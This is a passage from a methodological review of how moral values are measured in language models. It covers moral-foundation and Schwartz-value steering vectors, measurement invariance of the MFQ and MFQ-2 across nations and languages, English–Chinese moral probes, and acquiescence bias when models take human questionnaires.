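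Overlap also depends on the neutral texts. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, instead of pairing each sentence with its own neutral one, the average cosine rose to 0.53, about twice the moral figure. Researchers who use one control set for every foundation should expect their vectors to resemble one another for this reason alone.

### A test that could not succeed

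Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the six directions should form two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this. The test subtracts the average cosine between the groups from the average cosine within them, and repeats the calculation for every other way of dividing the foundations into two groups of three. The p-value is the proportion of all the splits for which this difference is at least as large as it is for the predicted one.

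With only ten distinct splits, the p-value could not fall below 0.10, so even a model organized exactly as the theory predicts would have failed the usual 0.05 test.

The p-values in OLMo-2 1B were far from significant, though. They ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, so at least three other splits always did as well or better. Reblitz-Richardson calls this a lack of evidence for the grouping, not proof that it is absent, and notes that nobody checked whether the method could recover groups known to exist. A simple check would have been to use three concepts from cooking and three from sailing.

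The placement of liberty also affects the answer. Landy and Bartels describe the split as a division of the original five foundations, which don't include liberty. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, liberty resembles authority and loyalty more than it resembles care, perhaps because texts about oppression and texts about disobedience both involve people in power. If we leave liberty out and recalculate from the published cosines, the predicted grouping appears faintly. The average cosine is 0.28 within groups and 0.24 between them at layer 7, and 0.29 and 0.23 at the last layer. The predicted split ranks second out of ten at both layers. Dropping a foundation after seeing the data is not a fair test, but it shows how much the negative result depends on the debatable choice to include liberty.

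The top-ranked split pairs care with sanctity, the pairing that Reblitz-Richardson found most often. It ranks high mainly because the other three foundations, fairness, loyalty and authority, resemble one another. Care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair, with a cosine at layer 7 of 0.23 compared with an average of 0.26.

Another result from the study is more worrying for anyone who wants to use these directions. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, five per foundation, in the larger OLMo-2 7B. The two care directions, one from each set of texts, had a cosine of 0.19. The two authority directions had a cosine of 0.07, and the average across the six foundations was 0.16. Reblitz-Richardson takes these positive values as evidence that the directions reflect something in the model and not just one dataset. That is reasonable,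 since random directions in so many dimensions would have cosines very close to zero.

Campbell and Fiske also require two measures of the same trait to agree more than measures of different traits that share a method. Directions for different foundations, built from the same set of texts, had an average cosine of 0.41 in one set and 0.62 in the other, at the layer the paper displays. The source of the texts seems to matter more than the foundation, just as the activity wheel mattered more than hunger or thirst. Some of the gap is an artifact, because five vignettes give a noisy direction and a shared neutral baseline inflates the cosines within each set. But a developer who downloads a "care vector" should not assume that it points the same way as another developer's.

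### A circle of twenty values

A theory that makes more predictions is easier to test. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges basic human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, caring for people close to you is near concern for everyone, while independence of thought is far from obedience to rules. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors reproduce this circle.

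They used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. If two values are k steps apart, the predicted similarity is cos(18° × k), which is 0.95 for neighbors, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Twenty values make 190 pairs, compared with 15 for six foundations. The researchers ranked the pairs by predicted similarity and by the actual cosine between the two values' vectors, then correlated the two rankings.

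The dataset has 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it. Most of the value-expressing answers are arguments written by people, while a language model wrote most of the neutral ones, so the vectors could easily have represented human authorship instead of the values. But the researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors before comparing them, which removes any difference between the two kinds of answer that is common to all the values. The main results also held when a model paraphrased both answers.

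Abootorabi and colleagues compared seven steering methods. Four derive the vector from differences between the activations for the two kinds of answer, as difference-in-means does. The other three adjust the vector using a training objective based on the model's answers, so they can produce any direction that changes the answer. The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

| Method | Derived from | Gain on the target value (percentage points) | Rank correlation with the circle |
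|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Activations | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| SAS | Activations | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 9.7 | 0.27 |
| OPT | Training objective | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| BiPO | Training objective | 8.9 | 0.12 |
| COLD-Steer | Training objective | 5.5 | 0.03 |

The gain is the increase in how often the model picked the value-expressing answer. OPT and ODESteer had almost equal gains, but only ODESteer's vectors showed a clear trace of the circle. A vector can therefore raise its target score without having the relationships to other values that its name implies. The comparison is less even in Llama-3.1-8B, because three of the activation-based methods gained 17.6 to 19.9 points and the other four methods gained only 6.0 to 7.5. But ODESteer was one of those four, and it again matched the circle (0.31) while the training-based methods did not.

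The reported p-value for the best correlation, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it assumes the 190 pairs are independent. The pairs come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs. Shuffling the value labels many times and recalculating the correlation each time would give a fairer p-value, and 20 values provide more than enough arrangements for that test.

A bigger concern is that the circle may come from the labels. The 25,517 items from the main source are based on 9,324 arguments, so the average argument supplied items for almost three values. If annotators often labeled the same argument both "caring" and "concern for all", the vectors for those neighboring values come from similar material and will point in similar directions, even if the model doesn't represent the values as compatible.

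Abootorabi and colleagues checked this by favoring arguments with only one label. In Qwen, CAA's correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and SAS's fell from 0.51 to 0.31. They point out that the correlation for the model's ordinary activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, which suggests that the mix of texts had changed. But fewer shared labels would lower that figure too. About half of the new sample still had several labels, so some of the remaining correlation may also come from shared labels. The activation-based methods kept their advantage in the new sample.

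### From angles to effects

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested how the vectors affect the model's answers, which makes their study more useful than one that only measures angles. They steered the model towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured how its answers about the other 19 changed. The resulting transfer matrix has 380 entries, one for each combination of a steered value and a different tested value.

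Some vectors raise every score, and some scores are easy to raise. The researchers removed both effects by subtracting row and column averages. Suppose steering towards caring raises the score for universal concern by 8 points. If steering towards caring raises scores by 5 points on average, universal concern rises by 4 points on average whichever value is steered, and the average over the whole matrix is 3, then the part specific to this pair is 8 − 5 − 4 + 3 = 2 points. (The 3 goes back in because the other two averages both include it.)

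If the circle describes the model's behavior, these remainders should be positive for neighboring values and negative for opposite ones. The activation-based methods mostly followed this pattern. On a scale where 1 means that transfer falls steadily with distance around the circle, they scored 0.33 to 0.83 in Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 in Llama. The training-based methods scored 0.08 to 0.20 in Qwen and below zero in Llama, where steering tended to help distant values more than close ones.

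The researchers conclude that a vector's geometry predicts its side effects better than its effect on the target does, but the evidence for that comparison is weak. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, the main transfer score correlated 0.84 with the match to the circle and 0.78 with the target gain, and 14 cases are too few to distinguish correlations this close. Shared labels could also contribute to the result, since a test of universal concern contains arguments that are partly about caring. Still, the transfer matrix shows what else will change, which a developer would want to know.

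The match to the circle also fell after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In Qwen, CAA's correlation dropped from 0.46 to 0.24 and SAS's from 0.51 to 0.33. Abootorabi and colleagues interpret this as a loss of value structure. It doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant has worse values, because Schwartz's circle summarizes how priorities vary between people, and an assistant could reasonably support both independence and obedience to rules when each is appropriate. But most people use instruction-tuned models, so results from base models may overstate how predictable steering will be for them.

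### Whether the two studies disagree

Abootorabi and colleagues also tested the grouping that Reblitz-Richardson failed to find. They built vectors for the six foundations of the revised theory from 1,200 items based on Reddit posts. They then took the average cosine similarity between foundations in the same group and subtracted the average between foundations in different groups. The differences were 0.04 to 0.10 for the activation-based methods and −0.03 to 0.03 for the other methods.

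These numbers are close to the 0.04 and 0.07 that Reblitz-Richardson's cosines give without liberty, so they do not clearly contradict the earlier result. The revised theory, which also has no liberty foundation, puts care and equality in one group and the other four foundations in another. Abootorabi and colleagues give no p-value for the separation. The kind of test that Reblitz-Richardson used would not have helped, because with only 15 ways to choose two foundations from six, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. Together, the two studies are compatible with either a weak grouping or none.

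Reblitz-Richardson took more care with the texts, pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one on a similar topic and using no sentence to represent more than one foundation. Abootorabi and colleagues test a far more demanding theory, use more varied models and also test behaviour. Their result for the circle is the best evidence so far that steering vectors can carry some of the structure that psychologists describe. But the result is modest, since a rank correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained.

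Neither study shows that a model holds values arranged in this way. A model that had only learned which values people mention together would produce similar angles, and perhaps similar transfer. To test this, researchers could build the same vectors from simple word counts. If word counts matched the circle as well as the activations did, the match would reflect which values appear together in the texts.

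Researchers should decide what would count as failure before running such a study. For the circle, a fair standard is a correlation higher than that of at least 95% of shuffled arrangements when no argument has more than one label. For the foundations, two care directions from different texts should resemble each other more than a care direction resembles a loyalty direction from the same texts. Reblitz-Richardson's figures do not meet that standard, although better-matched baselines and more vignettes might change the result. If a care vector raises authority as much as fairness once general effects are removed, the individualizing group does not accurately describe what steering does, even if the angles between the directions fit the theory.

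## Testing whether a measure means the same across cultures and languages

A questionnaire that works well in one country can give misleading scores in another. One care item in the MFQ-2 describes compassion for people who are suffering as "one of the most crucial virtues". If a translator turns this into "an important virtue", the claim is weaker, so people will agree with it more readily. Their care scores will rise even if they care no more about suffering than the people who read the original.

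Measurement invariance is the property that rules this out. Psychologists usually define it with a simple model of how somebody answers an item:

X = τ + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer and ξ is the person's level of the trait. The loading, λ, is how many points the answer rises when the trait rises by one. The intercept, τ, is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer.

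Suppose two people both have a trait level of 3, and λ is 0.8 in both languages. If the original item has an intercept of 0.5, the first person's expected answer is 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.9. If the milder translation has an intercept of 1.1, the second person's is 3.5. The difference of 0.6 comes entirely from the wording. If all six care items had the same fault, the error would be large compared with real differences between nations. In Atari and colleagues' data from 19 nations, average care scores ranged from 3.62 in Peru to 4.38 in Egypt, except in Japan, where the average was lower.

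Loadings can differ too. If λ is 0.8 in one language and 0.4 in another, a two-point difference in the trait changes the answer by 1.6 points in the first and 0.8 in the second. Researchers therefore distinguish several levels of invariance, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the same set of concerns appears at all |
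| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly a concern is related to other things, such as voting or giving to charity |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

To test a level of invariance, researchers fit the factor model to all groups at once, force the relevant quantities to be equal across groups, and check how much worse the model fits. A claim such as "Egyptians care more about purity than the Irish do" needs scalar invariance, the hardest of the three levels to achieve.

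### The original questionnaire abroad

The original MFQ has mostly failed to reach that level. Atari and colleagues cite a test by Iurino and Saucier (2020), who gave the 20-item short form to 8,055 people, mostly students, in 27 countries. Iurino and Saucier divided the countries into three sets of nine to revise the model in one set and check the revision in another. In every country in the first set, the standard five-factor model produced at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support.

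The researchers then derived a revised five-factor model from the pooled answers. Only half of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the foundation they were written to measure. The revised model ran properly in six of the nine countries in the second set, where 1,906 people had answered, and fitted worse at each level of invariance.

| Level tested | CFI (0.95 or more is good) | RMSEA (below 0.06 is good) |
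|---|---|---|
| Configural | 0.870 | 0.065 |
| Metric | 0.819 | 0.072 |
| Scalar | 0.621 | 0.100 |

The fit worsened most when the intercepts had to be equal across countries, so these countries' average scores are not comparable. In the third set, the model ran in only two of the nine countries.

This was a hard test for the MFQ because the short form has four items per foundation, too few to separate the relevance ratings from the agreement ratings, and because everybody answered the items in the same order, which can inflate the correlations between neighboring items. But a questionnaire on general beliefs about how society works performed much better among the same respondents, so the sample can't fully explain the MFQ's poor results.

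Doğruyol and colleagues (2019) reached a more favorable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*. They used the short form in 30 societies and found five factors in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, although item loadings differed between the two groups. This supports configural invariance but not metric invariance, so even correlations with the foundation scores may not be comparable. Atari and colleagues object to splitting societies into two groups. Pooling societies can also hide problems, because an item that sounds too strong in one non-WEIRD language and too weak in another may look normal on average.

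The MFQ had its worst results in Iran. Atari, Graham and Dehghani ran six studies with 1,945 people for *Foundations of morality in Iran*, and the MFQ failed all three levels of invariance in their comparison with the United States. They also had trouble translating some items, including one about condemning acts as "unnatural". *Qeirat*, roughly a protective sense of honor, came up in their interviews, and they propose it as an additional foundation in Iran. Invariance tests could not have revealed it because they only examine items already in the questionnaire, so a measure can pass them all and still leave out something that matters a great deal to the people answering.

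### What the revised questionnaire achieved

Atari and colleagues designed the MFQ-2 with these failures in mind. They dropped the relevance format and wrote 116 new statements, which people rate from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). They cut these to 90 after testing them in the United States and India. They then added Iran, because the original questionnaire had worked so badly there, and cut the list to 71. After testing those in the United States, Ecuador and China, they kept 50. They gave the 50 statements to 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each, and kept 36.

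The six-foundation structure fitted these 19 samples with a CFI of 0.896 and an RMSEA of 0.052. Atari and colleagues call this strong evidence of configural invariance. The RMSEA supports their claim, but the CFI is below the usual standard.

For the higher levels, they used alignment, which looks for a solution in which most loadings and intercepts are nearly equal across nations and a few differ a lot. It then estimates each nation's average despite these exceptions. By convention, the averages are trustworthy if no more than 25% of the loadings or intercepts are exceptions. Almost none of the loadings were exceptions. With six items and 19 nations, each foundation has 114 intercepts, so the published percentages can be converted to counts.

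| Foundation | Intercepts that differed | Out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | 6 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | 13 |
| Authority | 16.7% | 19 |
| Equality | 21.9% | 25 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | 28 |
| Purity | 39.5% | 45 |

Atari and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare nations on every foundation except purity, where they advise caution. This is a real improvement on the original MFQ, but the invariance is only approximate. Loyalty barely passed, since one more differing intercept would have brought its share to 25.4%, above the 25% limit. The worst purity item was the one about treating the human body like a temple. Its intercept was out of line in up to ten of the 19 nations, which isn't surprising, since the comparison means more to people who worship in temples.

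Purity has the least comparable scale and is also the foundation on which nations seem to differ most. Its correlation with cultural distance from the United States was 0.43, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the other foundations. The largest national differences are still unlikely to be just an artifact. The Egyptian average was 4.19 and the Irish average 2.51, and intercept bias would have to be very large on most of the six items to produce that gap of 1.68. Smaller gaps, such as the one between Mexico (2.81) and Colombia (2.98), are much less trustworthy.

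No test of this kind can detect a shift that affects all the items equally. If everyone in one country rated every care item 0.6 higher because of a local habit of answering generously, the whole difference would appear in the statistical model as a difference in the trait. With a loading of 0.8, the estimate of that country's care would be 0.75 too high (0.6 / 0.8), and no item would be flagged. The reverse may have happened in the Japanese sample, which had the lowest average of the 19 on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority. Japanese people may have weaker moral concerns of almost every sort, but it seems at least as likely that they are reluctant to say a statement describes them "extremely well". Asking people to rate some non-moral statements about themselves on the same scale would help distinguish between these explanations.

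The 19 samples also cast doubt on the individualizing and binding groups, which researchers have looked for inside language models. Atari and colleagues looked for clusters in the correlations among the foundations and found the two groups clearly in American data. In most of the 19 nations, however, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had two clusters, with care and equality together, while Peru had equality and purity together. A model whose directions do not form the two groups may therefore differ from Americans but still resemble people in general.

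In their steering experiment, Yu and colleagues combined equality and proportionality into one fairness score, which has a similar problem. The correlation between the two was about zero in Belgium (−0.04) and 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. The combined score makes some sense for the Emirati sample, but in Belgium it averages two unrelated concerns.

### Giving the questionnaire to models in several languages

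Researchers have scored multilingual models on the MFQ since at least 2022, when Hämmerl and colleagues published *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. The models in that study had trouble with negation and longer sentences, especially outside English. A model that fails to process the word "not" will misrate any item that contains it, and its score will change with the language for reasons unrelated to morality.

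In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models the official translations of the MFQ-2, 100 times in each of eight languages. Aksoy classed English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD and Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi as non-WEIRD. Two of the models had quite different patterns of average scores.

| Foundation | GPT-4o-mini, WEIRD | GPT-4o-mini, non-WEIRD | MistralNeMo, WEIRD | MistralNeMo, non-WEIRD |
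|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.64 | 4.27 | 3.97 | 3.13 |
| Equality | 2.59 | 3.08 | 2.66 | 2.40 |
| Proportionality | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.43 | 2.83 |
| Loyalty | 3.67 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 2.68 |
| Authority | 3.59 | 3.81 | 3.26 | 2.99 |
| Purity | 3.47 | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.60 |

Aksoy concludes that the models do not simply impose English moral norms on every language and that they adapt to linguistic and cultural context. The first claim is well supported, because scores clearly change with the language, but the second is doubtful. In people, greater cultural distance from the United States went with higher scores on all six foundations, but MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1 scored lower on all six in the non-WEIRD languages. A drop on every foundation looks more like a change in how a model uses the rating scale or understands the instructions than like a different moral outlook. This explanation fits GPT-4o-mini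 less well, because its equality score rose while its care score fell.

Nearly all of these differences are statistically significant, but that means little here because asking one model the same question 100 times is closer to asking one person 100 times than to asking 100 people. With enough repetitions, any change in wording will produce a significant difference, including the kind of change that moved the score from 2.9 to 3.5.

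Aksoy also compared the models with people in the six languages with enough human data. Of the 24 comparisons (four models by six foundations), 19 showed a significant difference, and the models were furthest from people in Arabic and Japanese. Interpreting these gaps as moral differences assumes that the items work the same way for people and models, which is a separate question from whether they work the same way in Arabic and French.

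*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that MFQ profiles changed with the language of the prompt, across six languages and several phrasings. It interprets the profiles more cautiously, as a supplementary check and not as direct evidence of a model's internal moral orientation, and relies on the models' decisions instead.

### Predicting what other people value

Asking a model to predict how other people would answer tests its knowledge of a population rather than any "values" of its own. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of the average person's answers in 48 nations with a survey of 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked several versions of GPT each question ten times per country, for a total of 103,680 answers, and ran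 similar tests on Llama and Gemini.

The models overstated how morally concerned people in the United States, Canada and Australia were, and understated it for people in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, an earlier report of the same research, found that the models especially overestimated care and underestimated purity.

Differences in intercepts could produce part of this result. In the earlier example, two people both have a trait level of 3, but one answers 2.9 and the other 3.5. A model that correctly rated them as equally caring, and so predicted 2.9 for both, would appear to underestimate the second person's moral concern by 0.6. The underestimates were largest on Purity, which is also the scale with the most inconsistent intercepts.

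But a general habit of giving high or low ratings is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the errors on care and purity went in opposite directions. The researchers also repeated the test in local languages with 4,666 people in nine countries, and the models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. A questionnaire based on the cooperation theory, with data from 63 countries, showed the same pattern. The evidence that models mispredict people's answers is strong, but the evidence that they stereotype people's values is somewhat weaker because it depends on the answers being comparable.

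The first claim is enough for many purposes. For example, a simulated survey that gets Nigerians' answers wrong is a bad survey, whatever the reason. Some social scientists have proposed using language models in place of survey respondents, and Zewail argues against this in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026).

Other models may not have the same Western advantage. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered moral questionnaires as if they were people from different countries. On the study's measure, the average distance from real respondents was 1.32 for Nigeria, 1.39 for France, 1.54 for Egypt, 1.96 for Ireland and 2.97 for Japan.

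A habit of giving low ratings also seems most likely in Japan, and one model's results fit that suspicion. The smallest Mistral model was further than any of the other five from respondents in France, Nigeria, Egypt and Ireland, but it was the closest to those in Japan. A model that gives low ratings whatever persona it is assigned would produce the same result, so this one probably had no special insight into Japanese morality. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) found flat answering of this kind in half of the models it tested.

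### Moral probes in English and Chinese

Questionnaire answers depend on how a model handles rating scales. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at activations in Llama-3.1 models to see whether the models represent a concept such as care the same way in English and Chinese.

They started from two lists of moral words, the English Moral Foundations Dictionary and a Chinese counterpart whose creators included concepts particular to Chinese culture, such as filial piety. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote pairs of virtuous and vicious texts around these words, like the animal shelter pair described earlier. The two endings had to be similar in length and structure, and the dictionary word had to appear in the ending it matched. This produced 4,208 English samples and 11,014 Chinese samples.

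The five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice, make ten categories. For each category and language, Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell texts in that category from a sample of texts in the other nine. They then tested every English probe on Chinese texts and every Chinese probe on English texts, and subtracted one accuracy from the other:

δ = accuracy (English to Chinese) − accuracy (Chinese to English)

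A probe that got 60% right from English to Chinese and 88% right from Chinese to English would have a δ of −0.28. Four of the largest values follow, with Hu and colleagues' explanations.

| Category | δ | Hu and colleagues' cultural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Care | about −0.28 | The Chinese concept includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence, which is broader than avoiding harm |
| Loyalty, vice | about −0.29 | The Chinese concept covers duties to family and community, and English "betrayal" is only one part of it |
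| Authority, virtue | about +0.22 | The English concept is a general idea of rank and respect, while the Chinese one is tied to particular hierarchies |
| Sanctity, virtue | about +0.30 | The English concept draws on varied religious writing, while the Chinese one is limited to particular rituals |

In four other categories, δ was between −0.06 and 0.06, which means that probes transferred about equally well, or equally poorly, in both directions. Transfer was good for sanctity vices, which are about filth and degradation, but poor for fairness vices, loyalty virtues and authority vices.

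Probes for sanctity vices transfer well between English and Chinese. The two languages share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must be using something more abstract than the words themselves. Hu and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the model's moral representations are partly shared between the languages, but their explanation of the asymmetries is much less well supported.

The cultural reading can explain either result. When the Chinese probe transfers better, Hu and colleagues say that the Chinese texts are rich in specific cultural content, such as the custom of greeting one's elders. When the English probe transfers better, they say that the Chinese texts are too specific. Without a rule set in advance for which kind of specificity helps, the cultural reading can't predict which probe will transfer better.

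The asymmetry may also come from where each probe puts its cut-off, rather than from how broad the concepts are. Suppose that a single activation tracks care in both languages. English texts average 0 when they are not about care and 4 when they are, so the English probe puts its cut-off at 2. Chinese texts average 2.5 and 4.5, so the Chinese probe puts its cut-off at 3.5. The Chinese cut-off sorts the English texts perfectly. The English cut-off puts all the Chinese texts on the care side, which classifies half of them correctly if the two kinds are equally common. This gives a δ of −0.5, even though the model represents care along the same direction in both languages.

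This is a failure of invariance inside the model, because the English activations have an intercept of 0 and a loading of 4, while the Chinese ones have an intercept of 2.5 and a loading of 2. A researcher can check for this by subtracting each language's average activation before testing the probes. The English texts are then at −2 and 2 and the Chinese ones at −1 and 1, so both cut-offs are 0 and the asymmetry disappears.

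### Other explanations for the asymmetry

The English and Chinese texts also differ in content because they come from different dictionaries. In the examples that Hu and colleagues print, an English care text describes somebody volunteering as a caregiver, while a Chinese one describes somebody greeting an elderly neighbor and asking about her health. The Chinese loyalty virtues include an official refusing bribes, which an English speaker would classify as fairness, and the Chinese authority vices include organizing a protest. Hu and colleagues call such cases cultural drift. These cases may well reflect real differences in how the dictionaries' compilers classify conduct, but the same differences would appear in any model trained on these labels, whatever it had learned about Chinese or Western morality.

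The amount of text is a less likely cause. The dataset has more than two and a half times as many Chinese samples as English ones, which should help the Chinese probes in every category, but the English probes did better on authority and sanctity virtues.

Gemini wrote the texts separately in each language, so poor translation in the usual sense is not the issue. The quality of the writing still matters, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people did not check the texts on a large scale. In one English example of disloyalty, the narrator uses the dictionary word "infidel" but is being loyal, because he or she is criticizing the infidel for undermining the group's goals. In the matching Chinese example, the narrator becomes a "national pest" who greedily plunders resources during a crisis, which is clearly disloyal. If this contrast is typical, the Chinese probe for disloyalty was trained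 on clearer examples, and the large δ in that category reflects a difference in label quality.

Llama's training data might also explain the asymmetries. When choosing among all ten categories, the English probes were about 65% accurate when tested in English, slightly better than the 63% for Chinese probes tested in Chinese. Hu and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of English the model was trained on. A model that represents Chinese less precisely could produce asymmetries in any subject, moral or not.

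Researchers could distinguish between several of these explanations by having bilingual speakers translate the English-dictionary texts into Chinese and the Chinese-dictionary texts into English, then training probes on all four sets.

| If the asymmetry is due to | Then it should |
|---|---|
| The dictionaries' content or labels | Follow the dictionary, whichever language the texts are in |
| A shift in the activations between languages | Disappear once each language's average has been subtracted |
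| Llama's weaker grasp of Chinese | Also appear for non-moral concepts, and shrink in a model trained on more Chinese |
| A broader moral concept in one language | Follow the language, survive the subtraction, and be absent for non-moral concepts |

The last of these explanations, Hu and colleagues' cultural reading, could still be right. *Ren* is certainly broader than avoiding harm. But the existing data fit the other three explanations about as well, and the examples suggest that the dictionaries and labels account for at least some of the asymmetry.

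### What an English steering vector does in another language

If a developer builds a care vector from English texts and wants to use it in an assistant for Chinese speakers, the evidence determines what they can claim about the vector.

If the English direction separates Chinese texts about care from other Chinese texts, it carries some information about care in Chinese. But Hu and colleagues' probes for care transferred badly from English to Chinese, which is the transfer the developer needs. This is a reason for caution whichever explanation of the asymmetry is correct. Transfer of a probe also shows only that the information is present, not that adding the vector will change what the model writes in Chinese.

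To say that the vector raises the model's care score in Chinese, the developer has to steer the model in Chinese and measure the change. Fortunately, this does not require scalar invariance. If steering raises the trait from ξ₁ to ξ₂, the change in the expected answer is

(τ + λξ₂) − (τ + λξ₁) = λ(ξ₂ − ξ₁)

A translation that makes everyone agree more readily doesn't bias the comparison of answers before and after steering, because the intercept cancels. This assumes that steering doesn't change the intercept, so the developer still has to rule out a change in the general tendency to agree.

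Comparing the size of the effect in two languages also requires equal loadings. Suppose the vector raises the trait by 0.5 in both languages, but the loading is 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Chinese. The score will rise by 0.4 in English and only 0.2 in Chinese. A developer who concluded that the vector was half as effective in Chinese, and doubled its strength to compensate, would end up steering the assistant twice as hard in Chinese as in English. To claim that the steered model has the same level of care in both languages, the developer would need equal intercepts too. Evidence that the MFQ-2's care scale works well in people is not enough to show that they are equal.

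The vector may still not cover everything Chinese speakers mean by care. A score on a translated English questionnaire can't rule this out, because the questionnaire may omit the same things. The developer also needs test cases that Chinese speakers wrote from scratch. If the vector makes the assistant gentler with a user who is in pain, but no more likely to suggest that a user check on an elderly neighbor, it has carried over only the part of care in the English texts.

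## Testing whether a human questionnaire can be scored on a model

A questionnaire that keeps its meaning when translated from English to Chinese can still lose it when given to a model instead of a person. Researchers usually check this with internal consistency and factor analysis. Both methods compare many respondents, so researchers have to decide what counts as a respondent when a model takes the test.

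### What counts as one respondent

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws a different individual. Sühr and colleagues still listed this as an open problem three years later, in *Position*. Researchers use three kinds of respondent, and the choice changes what their statistics mean.

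| One respondent is | A high alpha shows that | Factor analysis describes |
|---|---|---|
| One run of a single model | Random changes in one answer go with random changes in the others | Patterns in the model's randomness |
| One persona that a model plays | The model plays each persona consistently | Which traits the model expects to find together in people |
| One model among many | Models that rate one care item highly also rate the others highly | How models differ from one another |

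Aksoy repeated the MFQ-2 100 times per language with each model. If a model's answers to the care items vary from run to run only through small, independent random noise, the items won't correlate across runs, so Cronbach's alpha will be about zero even though the answers are stable. Sühr and colleagues had a similar problem in 2023. Without personas, the models' answers varied too little for factor analysis, even with the randomness turned up.

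Assigning personas to a model produces plenty of variation in its scores, but that variation comes from the personas the researcher chose. Cronbach's alpha calculated across 100 personas therefore measures how consistently the model plays each one. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) sensibly scores the stability of a model's Moral Foundations Questionnaire ratings separately from how much its scores change with the persona.

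Treating each model as a respondent is closest to what psychologists do with people, but good samples are hard to get. With 25 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.4. Models are also less independent than people. *Position* notes that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard are built on a small number of pretrained ones.

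A developer who steers a single model has none of these populations. An alpha calculated across 50 models doesn't show that scores on the care items will change together when the developer adds a vector to one model.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

The 2023 study by Sühr and colleagues is the classic example of how scoring a human questionnaire on a model can go wrong. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long superseded, questionnaires about the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. Unlike the MFQ, these questionnaires contain reversed items, where agreement means less of the trait.

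In the first experiment, the models answered 50 items on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online. The researchers scored each reversed item by subtracting the answer from 6, and defined agree bias as the average score on ordinary items minus the average score on reversed ones. Somebody who answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores 4 on the first and 2 on the second, a bias of 2.

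The bias is F + R − 6, where F is the average answer to ordinary items and R is the average raw answer to reversed ones. The average person's bias was close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of about 1.5. A bias of 1.5 means that the model's average answer to statements and their opposites was 3.75, well on the "agree" side.

The same habit would be undetectable on the MFQ. A model that leaned towards "agree" by 0.75 points would look more caring, loyal and concerned with purity.

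*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for acquiescence bias in surveys of people, and notes that an earlier comparison of models with people found no consistent pattern in the models. Sühr and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have strengthened models' tendency to agree, if the people rating the answers preferred ones that agreed with them.

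### How a scale can look reliable and measure something else

In the second experiment, the models answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire while playing 100 personas, each described in a few short statements such as "I love to hike." In people, the items for each trait load mainly on that trait's factor, and reversed items load in the opposite direction. None of the models reproduced that structure, and only GPT-4 showed even a limited separation between ordinary and reversed items.

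Yet alpha looked healthy. The table shows results from the version in which each model could see its earlier answers.

| Respondents | Average alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

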